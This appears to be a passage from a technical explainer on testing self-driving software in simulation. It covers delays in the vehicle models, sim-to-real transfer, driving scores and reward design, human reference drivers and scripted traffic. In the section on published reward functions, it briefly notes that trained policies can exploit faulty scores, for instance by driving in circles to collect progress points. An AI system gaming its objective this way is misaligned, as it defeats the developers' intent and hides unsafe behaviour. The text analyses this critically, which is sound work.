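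The opposite error affected comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance software openpilot. Its older simulator redrew recorded video from a slightly different position. The images became distorted as the car moved away from the recorded position, and the company's companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* gives a typical limit of less than 4 metres. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, while the recorded driver kept a steady speed, is 4 metres behind the recording in just over a second, so a tester could hardly use this simulator to check an emergency stop. According to *openpilot 0.11* (2026), policies trained in this simulator had little training in changing speed and did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway.

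A developer can also restrict the policy to actions that both the simulated car and the real car can carry out. *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy that chose the next point for the car to reach and left the steering to separate control software. That software differed between the simulator and the real car, so the researchers allowed only points within 5 metres that both cars could reach.

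### From a command to a new position

Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles is travelling straight at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the policy commands the front wheels to turn 1 degree to the left. A simulator that models the delay from computers and data links first holds the command in a queue, here for 0.1 seconds. During that time the car travels 2 metres, still going straight.

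The steering motor then starts to turn the wheels. Ilie and colleagues model this with a first-order lag,

rate of change of the steering angle = (commanded angle − actual angle)/*T*,

where *T* is a time constant that depends on the car. If *T* is 0.2 seconds, the wheels complete 39% of the turn in the first 0.1 seconds and 63% in the first 0.2. The model can also cap the angle and the speed at which the motor turns the wheels.

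The achieved steering angle, *δ*, now determines where the car goes. In the *kinematic bicycle model*, which merges each pair of wheels into one, the position (*x*, *y*) of the rear axle, the heading *ψ* and the speed *v* change at the rates

*x*: *v* cos *ψ*;  *y*: *v* sin *ψ*;  *ψ*: *v* tan *δ*/*L*;  *v*: *a*.

Here *L* is the distance between the axles and *a* is the achieved acceleration, which also follows its command after a delay and builds up gradually. At the full 1 degree of steering, the heading changes by 7.4 degrees per second.

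After 0.2 seconds, the car with the delay and the lag has turned by 0.16 degrees, while a car that responded instantly would have turned by 1.5 degrees. After one second, the first car has moved 0.7 metres to the left and the second 1.3 metres. The two simulators use the same equations for the chassis, but the 0.6-metre difference could determine whether the car clears a parked van.

### How detailed the vehicle model has to be

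The simplest useful model of the car's motion is a point mass, which has a position, a speed and a limit on its acceleration. It is good enough for simulating following another car or braking in a straight line, provided the acceleration limit and the delay before the car responds to a command are right. It has no heading, so it cannot show whether a car can get round a corner.

The kinematic bicycle model is easy to set up because, as *BayesRace* (2020) notes, it needs only two lengths, both of which an engineer can measure on the car. But the model assumes that the wheels always roll exactly in the direction they point. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) explains that the equations include neither the car's mass nor the forces on its tyres, so they become less accurate at high speed.

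*Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) recommends using the bicycle model only when the sideways acceleration stays below half of what the grip allows. The limit comes from comparing the model with a much more detailed simulated car on curves of different radii. On a road that allows 7 metres per second squared, the limit is 3.5, so at 50 km/h the model is good enough for bends with a radius of at least 55 metres. On ice that allows only 1.5, the radius has to be at least 257 metres at the same speed, so a model that is adequate for a bend in summer may not be adequate when the bend is icy.

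Ordinary city driving on a dry road mostly stays within the limit. For urban driving, *Real-Time Constrained Trajectory Planning and Vehicle Control for Proactive Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses the kinematic bicycle model and adds a separate model of the steering motor. This addition is sensible because a steering delay affects even gentle driving.

A *dynamic* model calculates forces. A tyre that points slightly away from its direction of travel produces a sideways force. This force rises with the angle, peaks, and then falls as the tyre begins to slide. A linear tyre model includes only the rise, so it overestimates the force in a skid. The Pacejka model, a formula fitted to measurements, also includes the peak and the fall. The dynamic model that Ilie and colleagues use has 53 parameters. *BayesRace* calls it painful to run the several tests needed to find tyre, drivetrain and friction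 values.

In *Model Validity in Observers*, Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025) checked four dynamic models against a real Audi A6 over about 45 minutes of city and test-track driving. Every 0.02 seconds, they set each model to the car's true state, calculated the next state and recorded the error. Errors rose in all four models on drives where the sideways acceleration exceeded 0.5 g, about 4.9 metres per second squared. The average error in sideways speed rose from 0.020 to 0.038 metres per second for a bicycle model with linear tyres, and from 0.013 to 0.019 for one with Pacejka tyres. A four-wheeled model with Pacejka tyres did only slightly better, at 0.012 and 0.018, so the tyre formula mattered more than the number of wheels.

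The models in this test used wheel speeds and steering angles measured on the car, so their errors come from the chassis and tyre equations. Any delay between a command and the wheels' response would add further error. In a closed-loop test the errors would also accumulate, but here the models were reset at every step.

A tester can use the acceleration limits to decide which simulated drives need a dynamic model. If a policy passes using no more than half of the available grip, a bicycle model with the right delay is probably enough. If it passes by swerving hard, the tester should repeat the drive with a dynamic model. Emergency manoeuvres, which matter most for safety, are the most likely to need the dynamic model.

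### Six metres before the brakes work

At 20 metres per second, a car travels 6 metres in 0.3 seconds. If the simulator applies the brakes instantly but the real car takes 0.3 seconds to apply them, every emergency stop from that speed is 6 metres longer on the road.

If a policy starts braking at 7 metres per second squared when the car is 32 metres from a stationary lorry, the car therefore stops 3.4 metres short of the lorry in simulation, but hits it at 6 metres per second (22 km/h) on the road.

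At 20 metres per second the delay adds 21% to the stopping distance, and at 5 metres per second it adds 1.5 metres to a stopping distance of 1.8 metres. The proportional increase is larger at low speed because the distance travelled during the delay is proportional to speed, while braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. An unmodelled delay can matter a good deal in slow traffic, where cars drive close together. A policy that keeps checking its distance can recover by braking harder, but only if the car is not already braking as hard as it can.

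### Steering that was stable in simulation

A delay can do more damage to steering, because the policy keeps correcting its own corrections. Suppose the policy commands a sideways acceleration of −(6.25*y* + 5*u*), where *y* is the car's distance from the centre of the lane in metres and *u* is its sideways speed. The first term pulls the car towards the centre, and the second slows its sideways movement so that it doesn't overshoot. If the simulated car responds instantly and starts 0.4 metres off centre, it is within 2 centimetres of the centre after two seconds and never crosses it.

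Now suppose the real car carries out each command 0.3 seconds late. As the car approaches the centre, the policy commands counter-steering to straighten it, but the car responds too late and crosses to the other side. The policy then commands a correction for the new error, and the car again responds too late.

The swings die out only if the delay is shorter than a critical value *d*, at which the car swings from side to side at a constant width. The command has the right strength to sustain a swing of angular frequency *w* when *w*⁴ = 6.25² + 25*w*², which gives *w* = 5.1 radians per second. It has the right timing when tan(*wd*) = 5*w*/6.25, which gives *d* = 0.26 seconds. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the swings grow by about 70% every 1.3 seconds until the car leaves its lane or reaches a steering limit. A gentler policy that commands −(*y* + 2*u*) remains stable with delays of up to 0.65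 seconds, but it returns the car to the centre more slowly.

In the bicycle model, the sideways acceleration from a given steering angle grows with the square of the speed, so the same angle produces nine times the sideways acceleration at 90 km/h as at 30 km/h. A policy that doesn't adjust its steering for speed might be stable in town but oscillate on a motorway.

*Compensation of Sensor and Actuator Imperfections for Lane-Keeping Control* describes a controller that its developers designed and tested in simulation. In its first tests on a real vehicle, sensor delays and imperfect actuators made it perform much worse and become unstable. The developers then added a filter that predicts the delayed sensor data. *Adaptive Actuator Delay Compensation for a Vehicle Lateral Control System* (2023) also reports that steering lag often causes oscillation and sometimes instability. Even so, Chen,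 Vörös and colleagues (2026) say in *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions* that earlier studies often ignored this lag.

### Policies that moved from a simulator to a real car

Osiński and colleagues ran an early test with a full-sized passenger car. They trained ten kinds of policy in the CARLA simulator and drove them more than 400 times on nine real routes, about 2.5 km in total, at 15 to 30 km/h. The policies steered ten times a second, and a separate controller held the speed. The main score was the share of the distance the car covered before or between takeovers by a safety driver. They had measured the real car's largest steering angle and its steering delay and set CARLA to match.

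The best policies drove much of the distance themselves, so simulated practice was useful. The simulator was much less useful as a test, because among policies that drove at least decently, the simulated score was a poor predictor of the score on the road. The vehicle model may not be the cause, since the simulator also had different images and no moving cars or pedestrians. The road score was more clearly related to how closely each policy's steering matched a human driver's on recordings of seven routes, though the researchers considered that result statistically weak.

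During training, one policy chose from a fixed list of 23 steering angles. On the road, it used the average of those angles, weighted by their probabilities, and wobbled severely from side to side. The wobble almost disappeared after further training that discouraged large network weights and made the policy's choices less random. The car and its delay had not changed, so the wobble came at least partly from the policy being too sensitive for the car, and not only from a delay missing from the simulation.

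*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes comma.ai's more recent attempt. The driving policy outputs a curvature and an acceleration. A vehicle model delays the steering, adds wind and varies some of its parameters at random. The images come from one of two simulators. The older one redraws recorded video, and the newer one is a *world model*, a neural network that generates video of what would happen next. After running unit tests in a third simulator, MetaDrive, comma.ai collected driving data from 500 users over about two months.

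The policies worked well enough for comma.ai to release them in openpilot, and the company describes their performance on the road as great. But in the trial the policies only steered, while conventional cruise control set the speed, and a human driver could take over. The trial is therefore evidence that the steering transferred to many real cars, but not about emergency braking or how often the car would crash without a driver to correct it.

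The world model got the car's response wrong in a new way. When Goff and colleagues commanded a shift to one side, the generated video showed the car moving less far than it should have. If the same command moves a real car a metre but the simulated one only 80 centimetres, steering is weaker in the test than on the road, and the test could miss an oscillation. *openpilot 0.11* reports that comma.ai improved the match with a setting that makes the video generator follow the commanded motion more closely. The company checked the match with a separate network that estimates the car's motion from the generated images.

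That release was the first in which comma.ai trained its driving policy entirely in a world model. The policy was better at settling on a suitable highway speed, and users of the test version came to prefer its speed control to openpilot's adaptive cruise control. Their preference suggests that the missing speed changes had been a problem, but it measures satisfaction, and safety would need a separate measure.

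### Fitting the model to the car

The first way to correct a simulated car's wrong response is to fit the vehicle model's parameters to the real car. Ilie and colleagues did this for a one-tenth-scale car that they wanted to make able to recover from skids. They measured its mass and dimensions directly. To estimate 29 other parameters, including the lag constants and 21 tyre coefficients, they drove the car by hand, replayed the same commands in the simulator and searched for the values that brought the simulated motion closest to the real motion. They compared the motions in 1.5-second windows and reset the simulated car to the real car's measured state at the start of each, because a policy that constantly corrects itself depends on short-term accuracy. They then checked the fit on recordings they had not used in the search.

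Fitting a simulator to measurements of the real car works only if the simulator models the right mechanisms. Suppose the real car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a 0.3-second delay, but the simulator has no delay. From 20 metres per second, the real car stops in 34.6 metres, and the simulator can match that distance if the fit lowers its braking to about 5.8 metres per second squared. But from 10 metres per second, the simulated car then stops in 8.6 metres and the real one in 10.1, so the simulated car can pass a test that the real car would fail. From 30 metres per second, the simulated stopping distance is more than 4 metres too long.

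The recordings also have to cover the kinds of driving in the test. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a simulated vehicle with a small, slow real one. The simulated turning radius was 0.16 metres too small for right turns and 0.81 metres too small for left turns, which was 45% of the real radius. The error was probably larger for left turns because the developers had calibrated the model on right turns. It disappeared when the real vehicle carried out the commands and only its surroundings were simulated.

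Even a well-fitted simulator can become inaccurate as the car changes. Ilie and colleagues found that fitting narrows the gap between the simulation and the real car but doesn't close it, partly because battery level and tyre wear change how the car moves. A fit for one car may also be wrong for another. According to *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025), the steering delay differs between individual cars of the same model, so comma.ai added a program that estimates the delay while the car is driving. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) began using that estimate.

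### Varying the model at random

The second remedy is to vary the parameters that remain uncertain. In training, this is called *domain randomisation*. The policy is trained on many slightly different simulated cars and, ideally, learns to drive all of them. This method assumes that the real car lies within the range of variation and that one policy can handle the whole range.

Ilie and colleagues varied only the steering and acceleration limits, the steering lag and four influential tyre parameters. They usually changed each by about 5%, and never by more than 15%. Variation that small still requires a good fit. If the fitted lag is 0.2 seconds, training never includes a lag above 0.23 seconds, which is little help if the true value is 0.3. In 179 runs on the physical car, the policy trained with fitting, lag modelling and randomisation did better than a conventional path-following controller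 in all three kinds of skid tested. In one kind, it recovered half the time, while the other controller never did.

Randomising the simulated car over a wider range does not always help. Osiński and colleagues randomised the target speed, the strength and bias of the steering, the delay and the noise in the car's own measurements. Both of the policies they trained this way did poorly on the real car. They suspected that the variations did not match what the real car required, or that policies with a memory had overfitted to the simulator. Too wide a range can also make a policy too cautious, because it learns to allow for behaviour that no real car has. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a reasonable approach, used for a racing drone. The drone's developers measured the delay and put it in the simulator, and randomised only quantities that are hard to measure, such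 as air drag.

In these two car studies, each simulated drive kept one set of random values throughout. A policy trained this way has driven on slippery roads and dry roads, but it may never have driven on a dry road with a patch of ice.

In testing, the developer keeps the policy fixed and runs it with many versions of the car. Combined errors matter here, as they did in the braking test. The lane-keeping policy that becomes unstable when the delay exceeds 0.26 seconds is stable with a delay of 0.2 seconds. It is also stable with no delay if the car responds to steering 40% more strongly than expected. With both changes together, the car's swings grow. Testing random combinations can find such cases, but the share of simulated cars that pass is the probability that a real car will pass only if the random values occur as often in the simulator as they do on the road.

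## The built-in score and whether it measures good driving

A simulation can reproduce the real car's response to every command and still give the wrong result if its score doesn't measure good driving. Suppose the tested car overtakes a cyclist at 50 km/h, leaving a gap of 30 centimetres. If the score deducts points only for contact, the car gets full marks. The real car would leave the same gap, so the physics is right, but a driving examiner would fail the car. Making the simulated tyres, brakes or camera images more realistic would not correct the result.

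### Collisions, progress, comfort and rules

Most driving scores combine measurements of whether the car hit anything, how far it got, how smoothly it drove and whether it kept to the traffic rules. The NAVSIM benchmark takes a policy's plan for the next four seconds and moves a simulated car along it while the other road users replay a recording. Its original score for each scene is

score = *N* × *A* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*C*)/12.

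- *N* is 1 if the car causes no collision, ½ if it hits a stationary object and 0 if it hits another road user.
- *A* is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves it.
- *P* is the car's progress along the route, from 0 to 1, as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve.
- *T* is 1 unless the car comes within about a second of a collision, assuming that everyone keeps the same speed and direction. Otherwise it is 0.
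- *C* is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within comfort limits, and otherwise 0.

The terms outside the brackets multiply the rest, so a car that hits a pedestrian scores zero however far and smoothly it drove. The terms inside the brackets add up, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. A car that makes full progress in comfort but comes within a second of a crash scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that never moves, although the road ahead is clear, also scores 7/12. The formula therefore treats a near miss and a needless wait as equally bad. Whether they are is a judgement about what matters, which no measurement of cars or roads could settle.

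The original formula has no term for traffic lights, so a car that drives through a red light at an empty junction can score 1. A later version of NAVSIM multiplies the score by two more terms, one for traffic lights and one for driving in the correct direction. The cyclist still does not lower the car's score, because *T* checks whether paths meet, and the car's and cyclist's paths are parallel.

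### Staying in the lane

Many research tests use a much simpler score, in which the car passes if it stays in its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of cars that pass despite driving badly. In one, a car in CARLA runs a red light without leaving its lane. In the other, a car in the simulator BeamNG.tech fails to slow for a speed bump and heads towards solid posts at 50 km/h.

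Birchler and colleagues compared the lane measure with human judgement by showing simulated drives to 50 people, first on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. The participants rated the safety of each drive from 1 to 5. On the whole they agreed with the lane measure, giving higher ratings to drives in which the car stayed in its lane.

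Participants' ratings differed from the lane measure on how bad a failure was. When the car left its lane, participants rated the drive as much less safe if there were obstacles on the road, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The lane measure records the same failure with or without obstacles. When the car stayed in its lane, obstacles made no significant difference to the ratings.

However, human ratings can't readily replace the lane measure. In some of the CARLA drives, participants could control the car's speed from a keyboard while the software steered, and they felt significantly safer. They may have chosen better speeds, but one participant attributed the feeling to being able to take control when needed, which is not a property of the driving policy.

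Participants also rated how realistic the simulators were. Of their comments, 46 were about how the scenery, cars and other objects looked, and only 10 were about whether the traffic followed rules and common sense. People aged 18 to 30 rated the realism 17% higher than older participants did. Impressions of realism therefore depend on the viewer and often on the graphics. Most participants came from academic computer science, and the study did not compare their safety ratings with actual crash risk. It therefore shows where the lane measure and human opinion differ, but not which is closer to the truth.

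### How many trips a crash is worth

Any score that adds up rewards and penalties implies a tolerable level of risk, whether or not its designers chose one. Suppose a simulator gives 1 point for a completed trip and deducts 100 for a crash. A car that stays parked scores 0. A policy that crashes once for every 150 trips it completes earns 150 points and loses 100, so it scores higher than the parked car.

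The break-even point is 100 completed trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km long, a policy scores higher by driving than by staying parked as long as it covers more than about 1,000 km between crashes. The example driver in the discussion of the simulation lemma had one crash per 100,000 km. To set the break-even point at that rate, the score would have to deduct about 10,000 points for a crash.

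Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give a general method for this calculation. It takes a bad outcome, a safe default and a good outcome, and finds the probability *p* of the good outcome at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the default:

*G*(default) = *p* *G*(good) + (1 − *p*) *G*(bad),

where *G* is the total score for a drive. In the example, 0 = *p* − 100(1 − *p*), so *p* is 100/101. To convert the result into kilometres per crash, Knox and colleagues multiply the length of the route by *p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5. The extra half is there because they assume that the crash happens halfway along the route. For a 10 km trip, this gives 1,005 km.

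A developer can do this calculation before running any simulations. Under the NAVSIM formula, a car that stays still when it could drive off scores 7/12, while a perfect drive scores 1 and hitting another vehicle scores 0. A policy that hit a vehicle in five of every twelve such scenes and drove the other seven perfectly would get the same average score as one that never moved. NAVSIM's average may still rank planners sensibly, since a planner with fewer crashes usually scores higher. But a developer who wants to know whether a planner is safe enough to use has to check collisions separately.

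### What published scores reward

Knox and colleagues applied the method to reward functions from research on reinforcement learning for driving. They collected 19 papers and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described the reward function, the discount, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a drive, so they got the missing details by writing to the researchers.

Nine of the ten reward functions allowed a comparison between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven of those nine scored the crashed car higher. This can happen when the points for progress outweigh the penalty for crashing. If a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres and loses 20 for a crash, a car that crashes after 5 km ends with 30 points, while a parked car has none.

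The other two reward functions scored the parked car above a drive that was sure to end in a crash. But even the strictest of the nine would have scored a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 above the parked car. Knox and colleagues estimated that driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37. One of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game, to which road safety standards don't apply.

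Another common fault, found in at least 13 of the 19 papers, was to reward a way of driving instead of its results, for example by giving points for staying near the centre of the lane or deducting them for changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A policy trained on a faulty score may learn to exploit it, such as by driving in circles to collect the same progress points again.

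Eight research teams described how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the trained policy drove satisfactorily, so the weights had little to do with anyone's view of acceptable risk.

A low crash penalty can help early in training, when the policy crashes often and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. But this doesn't apply to a test, because the policy has already finished learning.

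These findings concern rewards used to train research prototypes. Most of the papers that rewarded a way of driving judged the finished policies by other measures, so the faults in the rewards did not necessarily distort the published results. But the faults do show that experienced researchers can write a score that ranks a crash above staying parked.

The other measures have gaps too. California requires companies to report disengagements, but a cautious safety driver takes over more often and so prevents more crashes, which makes the car look worse by distance per disengagement and better by distance per crash. Both figures leave out comfort, whether the car obeys the law, and almost everything else about a drive.

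Even progress is hard to measure. If a score rewards the share of the route completed, a service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although Knox and colleagues would prefer the one that cancels.

They suggest expressing every term in money, so that no one has to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $5 more than it costs, driving breaks even at one death per 2.3 million trips, or 23 million km. American drivers cover more than 100 million km per road death. On a score based on these figures, a car several times as deadly as a human driver would therefore rate higher than a car that stays parked. That comparison is the wrong one if the passenger would otherwise have driven.

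### Compared with which driver?

To compare Waymo's software with human drivers, Scanlon and colleagues at the company reconstructed real fatal crashes in simulation in 2021 and replaced one of the drivers with the software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of collisions and made a further 10% less severe.

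The selection of crashes favours the software, because the set includes only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. Software may fail in situations that people handle easily. For example, a Tesla on Autopilot once drove under the side of a trailer. A fairer comparison would also put simulated human drivers into situations where self-driving cars have crashed.

A comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers are used. By one estimate, intoxication accounts for about a third of the crashes caused by human error in the United States, speeding for 30% and distraction for 20%. Alcohol locks, speed limiters and attention monitors could prevent many of these. If the choice is between self-driving cars and new human-driven cars with this equipment, crashes that the equipment would have prevented should not count in the software's favour.

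This second objection is weaker if nobody is going to require the equipment, because today's drivers are then the realistic alternative. Studies of real crashes also use today's drivers as the baseline. For example, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Both objections could hold even if the simulator calculated every crash correctly, because they are about whether it answers the right question about safety.

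Waymo (2022) used a stricter comparison, a model called NIEON that represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger. In simulated crashes, NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions and the Waymo software prevented 75%. The comparison partly addresses the objection about drunk and distracted drivers, but it leaves out crashes that only software would have.

In June 2026, Waymo announced a more detailed model, the Reference Driver or ReD, which it uses to assess how well its software avoids crashes (Waymo, 2026). Waymo developed ReD with Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), and *Nature Communications* published the research. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company compared ReD to a behavioural crash dummy.

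The model calculates when and how a person would react to a danger. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025, manuscript) describes the steps. The model has to infer the other vehicle's position and speed from the angle that the vehicle fills in the driver's view and from how fast that angle is growing, and it cannot detect growth below a certain rate. It then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that obey the traffic rules, but it stops doing so if the vehicle starts to break them.

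Next, the model rates its current plan against those paths. The rating takes into account speed, lane position, harsh braking or steering, likely collisions and safety margins. A bad rating adds to a running total of "surprise". When the total reaches a threshold, the model tries a limited number of new plans and chooses the best of them. Moving the foot between the pedals adds another 0.2 seconds to the simulated response.

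In one simulation, the model was following another car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the car in front braked hard. The model took 0.6 seconds to detect the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to change pedals. It therefore began to brake after 1.4 seconds, after travelling 21 metres.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested the model, with the same parameters, in a third situation, where a car turned right into the driver's path without giving way. They report that the model closely reproduced average results from earlier research and detailed results from two driving-simulator studies.

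| Situation | Model runs | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 896 | Combined results of earlier simulator and road studies |
| Oncoming car crosses into the lane | 64 for each of three paths | 21 or 22 drives in a simulator for each path |
| Car turns into the driver's path | 96 for each of two versions | 26 drives in a simulator for each version |

When the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, the model typically started steering at least half a second later than people did. The other vehicle never reacted to the model, and the researchers programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each situation. The human data for two of the three situations came from driving simulators, so a standard for judging simulated tests depends partly on how people behave in simulators.

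A realistic human standard can also be a low one. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most of the human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. A policy that crashed just as often would match the model. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6% of its runs. How strict the standard is therefore depends partly on how much planning its designers think a person can do in a few seconds.

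### Computing the score on the road

A simulator can easily calculate a score because it stores the true position and speed of everything in the scene. A real car has to estimate these from its sensors. It can measure its own braking and the distance it has travelled fairly well, but it can only estimate its distance from a cyclist, and if its cameras miss the cyclist, there is no distance to score. Because the score relies on the same sensor data as the driving policy, the car could nearly hit the cyclist and still get a perfect score.

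Even a simulator that reproduced the world perfectly would not come with a reward function. On the road, a person taking over from driver-assistance software gives a rough signal that something was wrong, but nobody takes over in a simulator. A developer could train a program to predict takeovers from recordings, but the recordings contain the mistakes of the software driving at the time. If the next version brakes better but cuts corners, the program may have seen few drivers take over for corner-cutting, so the developer would have to keep retraining it as the driving software changes.

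In 2019, Holtman suggested that a score the car can compute could also be monitored during driving, and the car stopped if the score indicates trouble. This resembles his later advice to add safeguards that keep a real machine within the assumptions of its model. For example, if a policy always stayed at least two seconds from a collision in its simulated tests, a monitor could intervene whenever the real car had less time than that.

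The monitor needs a score that gives a warning in time, but a collision penalty applies only once a collision has happened. The expected future score would fall earlier, but it may be wrong in the same situations where the simulator is wrong. Simple physical quantities such as stopping distance are easier to check.

A monitor that triggers emergency braking still depends on the car's sensors. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a 0.3-second delay needs 34.6 metres to stop. If the monitor triggers the brakes 36 metres from a stationary lorry, the car stops with 1.4 metres to spare, provided the distance estimate is accurate. If the car overestimates distances by 10%, the lorry is really 32.7 metres away, and the car hits it at about 5 metres per second (18 km/h). To allow for this error, the monitor would have to trigger at an estimated distance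 of just over 38 metres.

A monitor that triggers a stop earlier causes more false alarms, and stopping is not always safe. A car that brakes hard because of a false reading may be hit from behind, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway endangers other people. So the developer has to test the policy and the monitor together, using a score that counts unnecessary stops as well as crashes.

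## Scripted cars and the policies that tolerate them

A simulator that models braking accurately and scores driving sensibly can still give the wrong result if the other drivers in it don't react to the car being tested. On a real road, people slow down when a car starts to pull out in front of them, speed up to keep it out, or wave it through. Many simulators replace these drivers with recordings, which do none of this. The result can still be correct for some policies, depending on how much they rely on other people's reactions.

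### Recordings, formulas and learned drivers

In log replay, the other road users repeat movements that real people made in a recording, which takes almost no computation. But those people were responding to the car that was there at the time, not to the car being tested.

The redrawn video in comma.ai's older simulator had the same limitation. A policy could steer towards a car in the next lane, and that car's driver would not brake or move over.

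Rule-following traffic calculates its own movements. A common choice is the intelligent driver model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration to

*a*(1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*w*/*s*)²), where *w* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*)).

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, *s* the gap to the vehicle in front, and Δ*v* the speed at which that gap is closing. The driver wants a gap *w*, the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀, the distance the car covers in *T* seconds, and an extra amount if the gap is closing. *a* is the car's maximum acceleration and *b* is its comfortable braking rate.

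Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 2 metres per second squared, *v*₀ is 15 metres per second, *s*₀ is 2 metres and *T* is 1.5 seconds. A car travelling at 12 metres per second is 18 metres behind one travelling at 8. Its desired gap is 37 metres, so it brakes at 3.6 metres per second squared, which is firm but realistic.

If the tested car cuts in at 8 metres per second only 3 metres ahead, the same formula gives braking of about 150 metres per second squared, some twenty times what a dry road allows. The formula has no reaction time, so the braking starts at once. A real driver would hit the tested car after three-quarters of a second, probably before touching the brake. Unless the simulator caps the braking and adds a delay, reckless driving by the tested car will look safe in this kind of traffic.

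Other simulators use hand-written rules. In CARLA, an autopilot drives the other cars, but pedestrians only follow simple paths. *End-to-end Methods for Autonomous Driving in Simulation* (Huang, 2021) points out that, unlike real people, these pedestrians do not try to protect themselves.

Learned traffic is controlled by a model trained either by imitating recorded drivers or by trial and error. Unlike the intelligent driver model on its own, it can steer, overtake and give way. It can also crash in ways its developers did not intend, so the tester has to work out which car was at fault.

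### A crash that would not have happened

The tested car is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) when it comes up behind a wobbling cyclist. In the recording, a human driver squeezed past. The tested car instead brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops after 3 seconds and 18 metres.

A replayed car is following 20 metres behind, also at 12 metres per second. Its driver had no reason to brake when the drive was recorded, so the replayed car keeps its speed. After 3 seconds it has covered 36 metres and is 2 metres from the tested car, which it hits a sixth of a second later, still at 12 metres per second.

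A real driver who took one second to react and then braked equally hard would have travelled 12 metres before braking and 18 metres while braking, or 30 metres in all. The tested car stopped 38 metres from where the driver started, so the real car would have stopped 8 metres short of it. The simulated crash is therefore a false failure, and a developer who adjusted the policy until it passed the test would be training it to drive too close to cyclists.

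Ignoring every collision from behind would remove this false failure, but it would also hide real ones. If the following car had been 10 metres back, its driver would have needed 30 metres to stop and had only 28. A policy that brakes hard for a plastic bag with a car that close behind has a fault. So the tester has to check whether a driver with a plausible reaction time could have stopped.

### A gap that no real driver would have left

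Replay can also let a bad policy pass. Suppose the tested car pulls out of a side road at 5 metres per second, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, when a car on the main road is 12 metres away and doing 15 metres per second. In the recording, its driver happened to start braking at that moment, at 3 metres per second squared, to turn into a petrol station. The gap shrinks to 2 metres after two seconds and then grows again, so the policy passes.

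The policy passed because the driver happened to be stopping for petrol, which had nothing to do with the policy. If the driver had not been stopping, the gap after one second of reaction time would have been down to 3 metres and closing at 8 metres per second. The cars would have collided even if the driver had then braked at 7 metres per second squared.

This false pass is harder to notice than the crash with the cyclist because engineers investigate collisions, and the merge ends without one.

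### When a script is good enough

A pass against scripted traffic is valid if the policy would also have been safe against every plausible response from other road users, or if the script was at least as hard for the policy as the worst of those responses.

Keeping a distance is the simplest way to be safe however other vehicles respond. Suppose the tested car follows another at 12 metres per second, 20 metres behind, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds. It needs about 14 metres to stop, so it would avoid a collision even if the car in front stopped dead. Its pass is therefore valid even though the recorded car in front never braked. The evidence for this is the 20-metre gap rather than the absence of a crash, so a tester using replay should record the gaps as well as the verdict.

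In the merge, the tester can make the script hard enough by replacing the recorded car with one that holds 15 metres per second whatever happens. The reckless policy then fails after 1.4 seconds, while a policy that waits until the other car is 30 metres away passes with 5 metres to spare. The waiting policy would therefore be safe from any driver who held that speed or slowed down, but not from one who accelerated to close the gap.

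A third policy pulls out when the other car is 20 metres away. A real driver who reacted after a second and slowed at a gentle 2 metres per second squared would stay 3 metres clear. With the scripted car, which never slows, the policy crashes. It depends on the other driver slowing slightly, which most drivers would do, but a test with scripted traffic cannot show that.

Scripted traffic is therefore adequate for testing policies that keep their distance, but not policies that negotiate for space, as driving in a busy city often requires. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider a rule that a car may change lanes only where everyone else could carry on uninterrupted. They reject it as over-cautious because such a car would block traffic. A developer who requires a policy to pass tests against cars that never give way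 is in effect imposing that rule.

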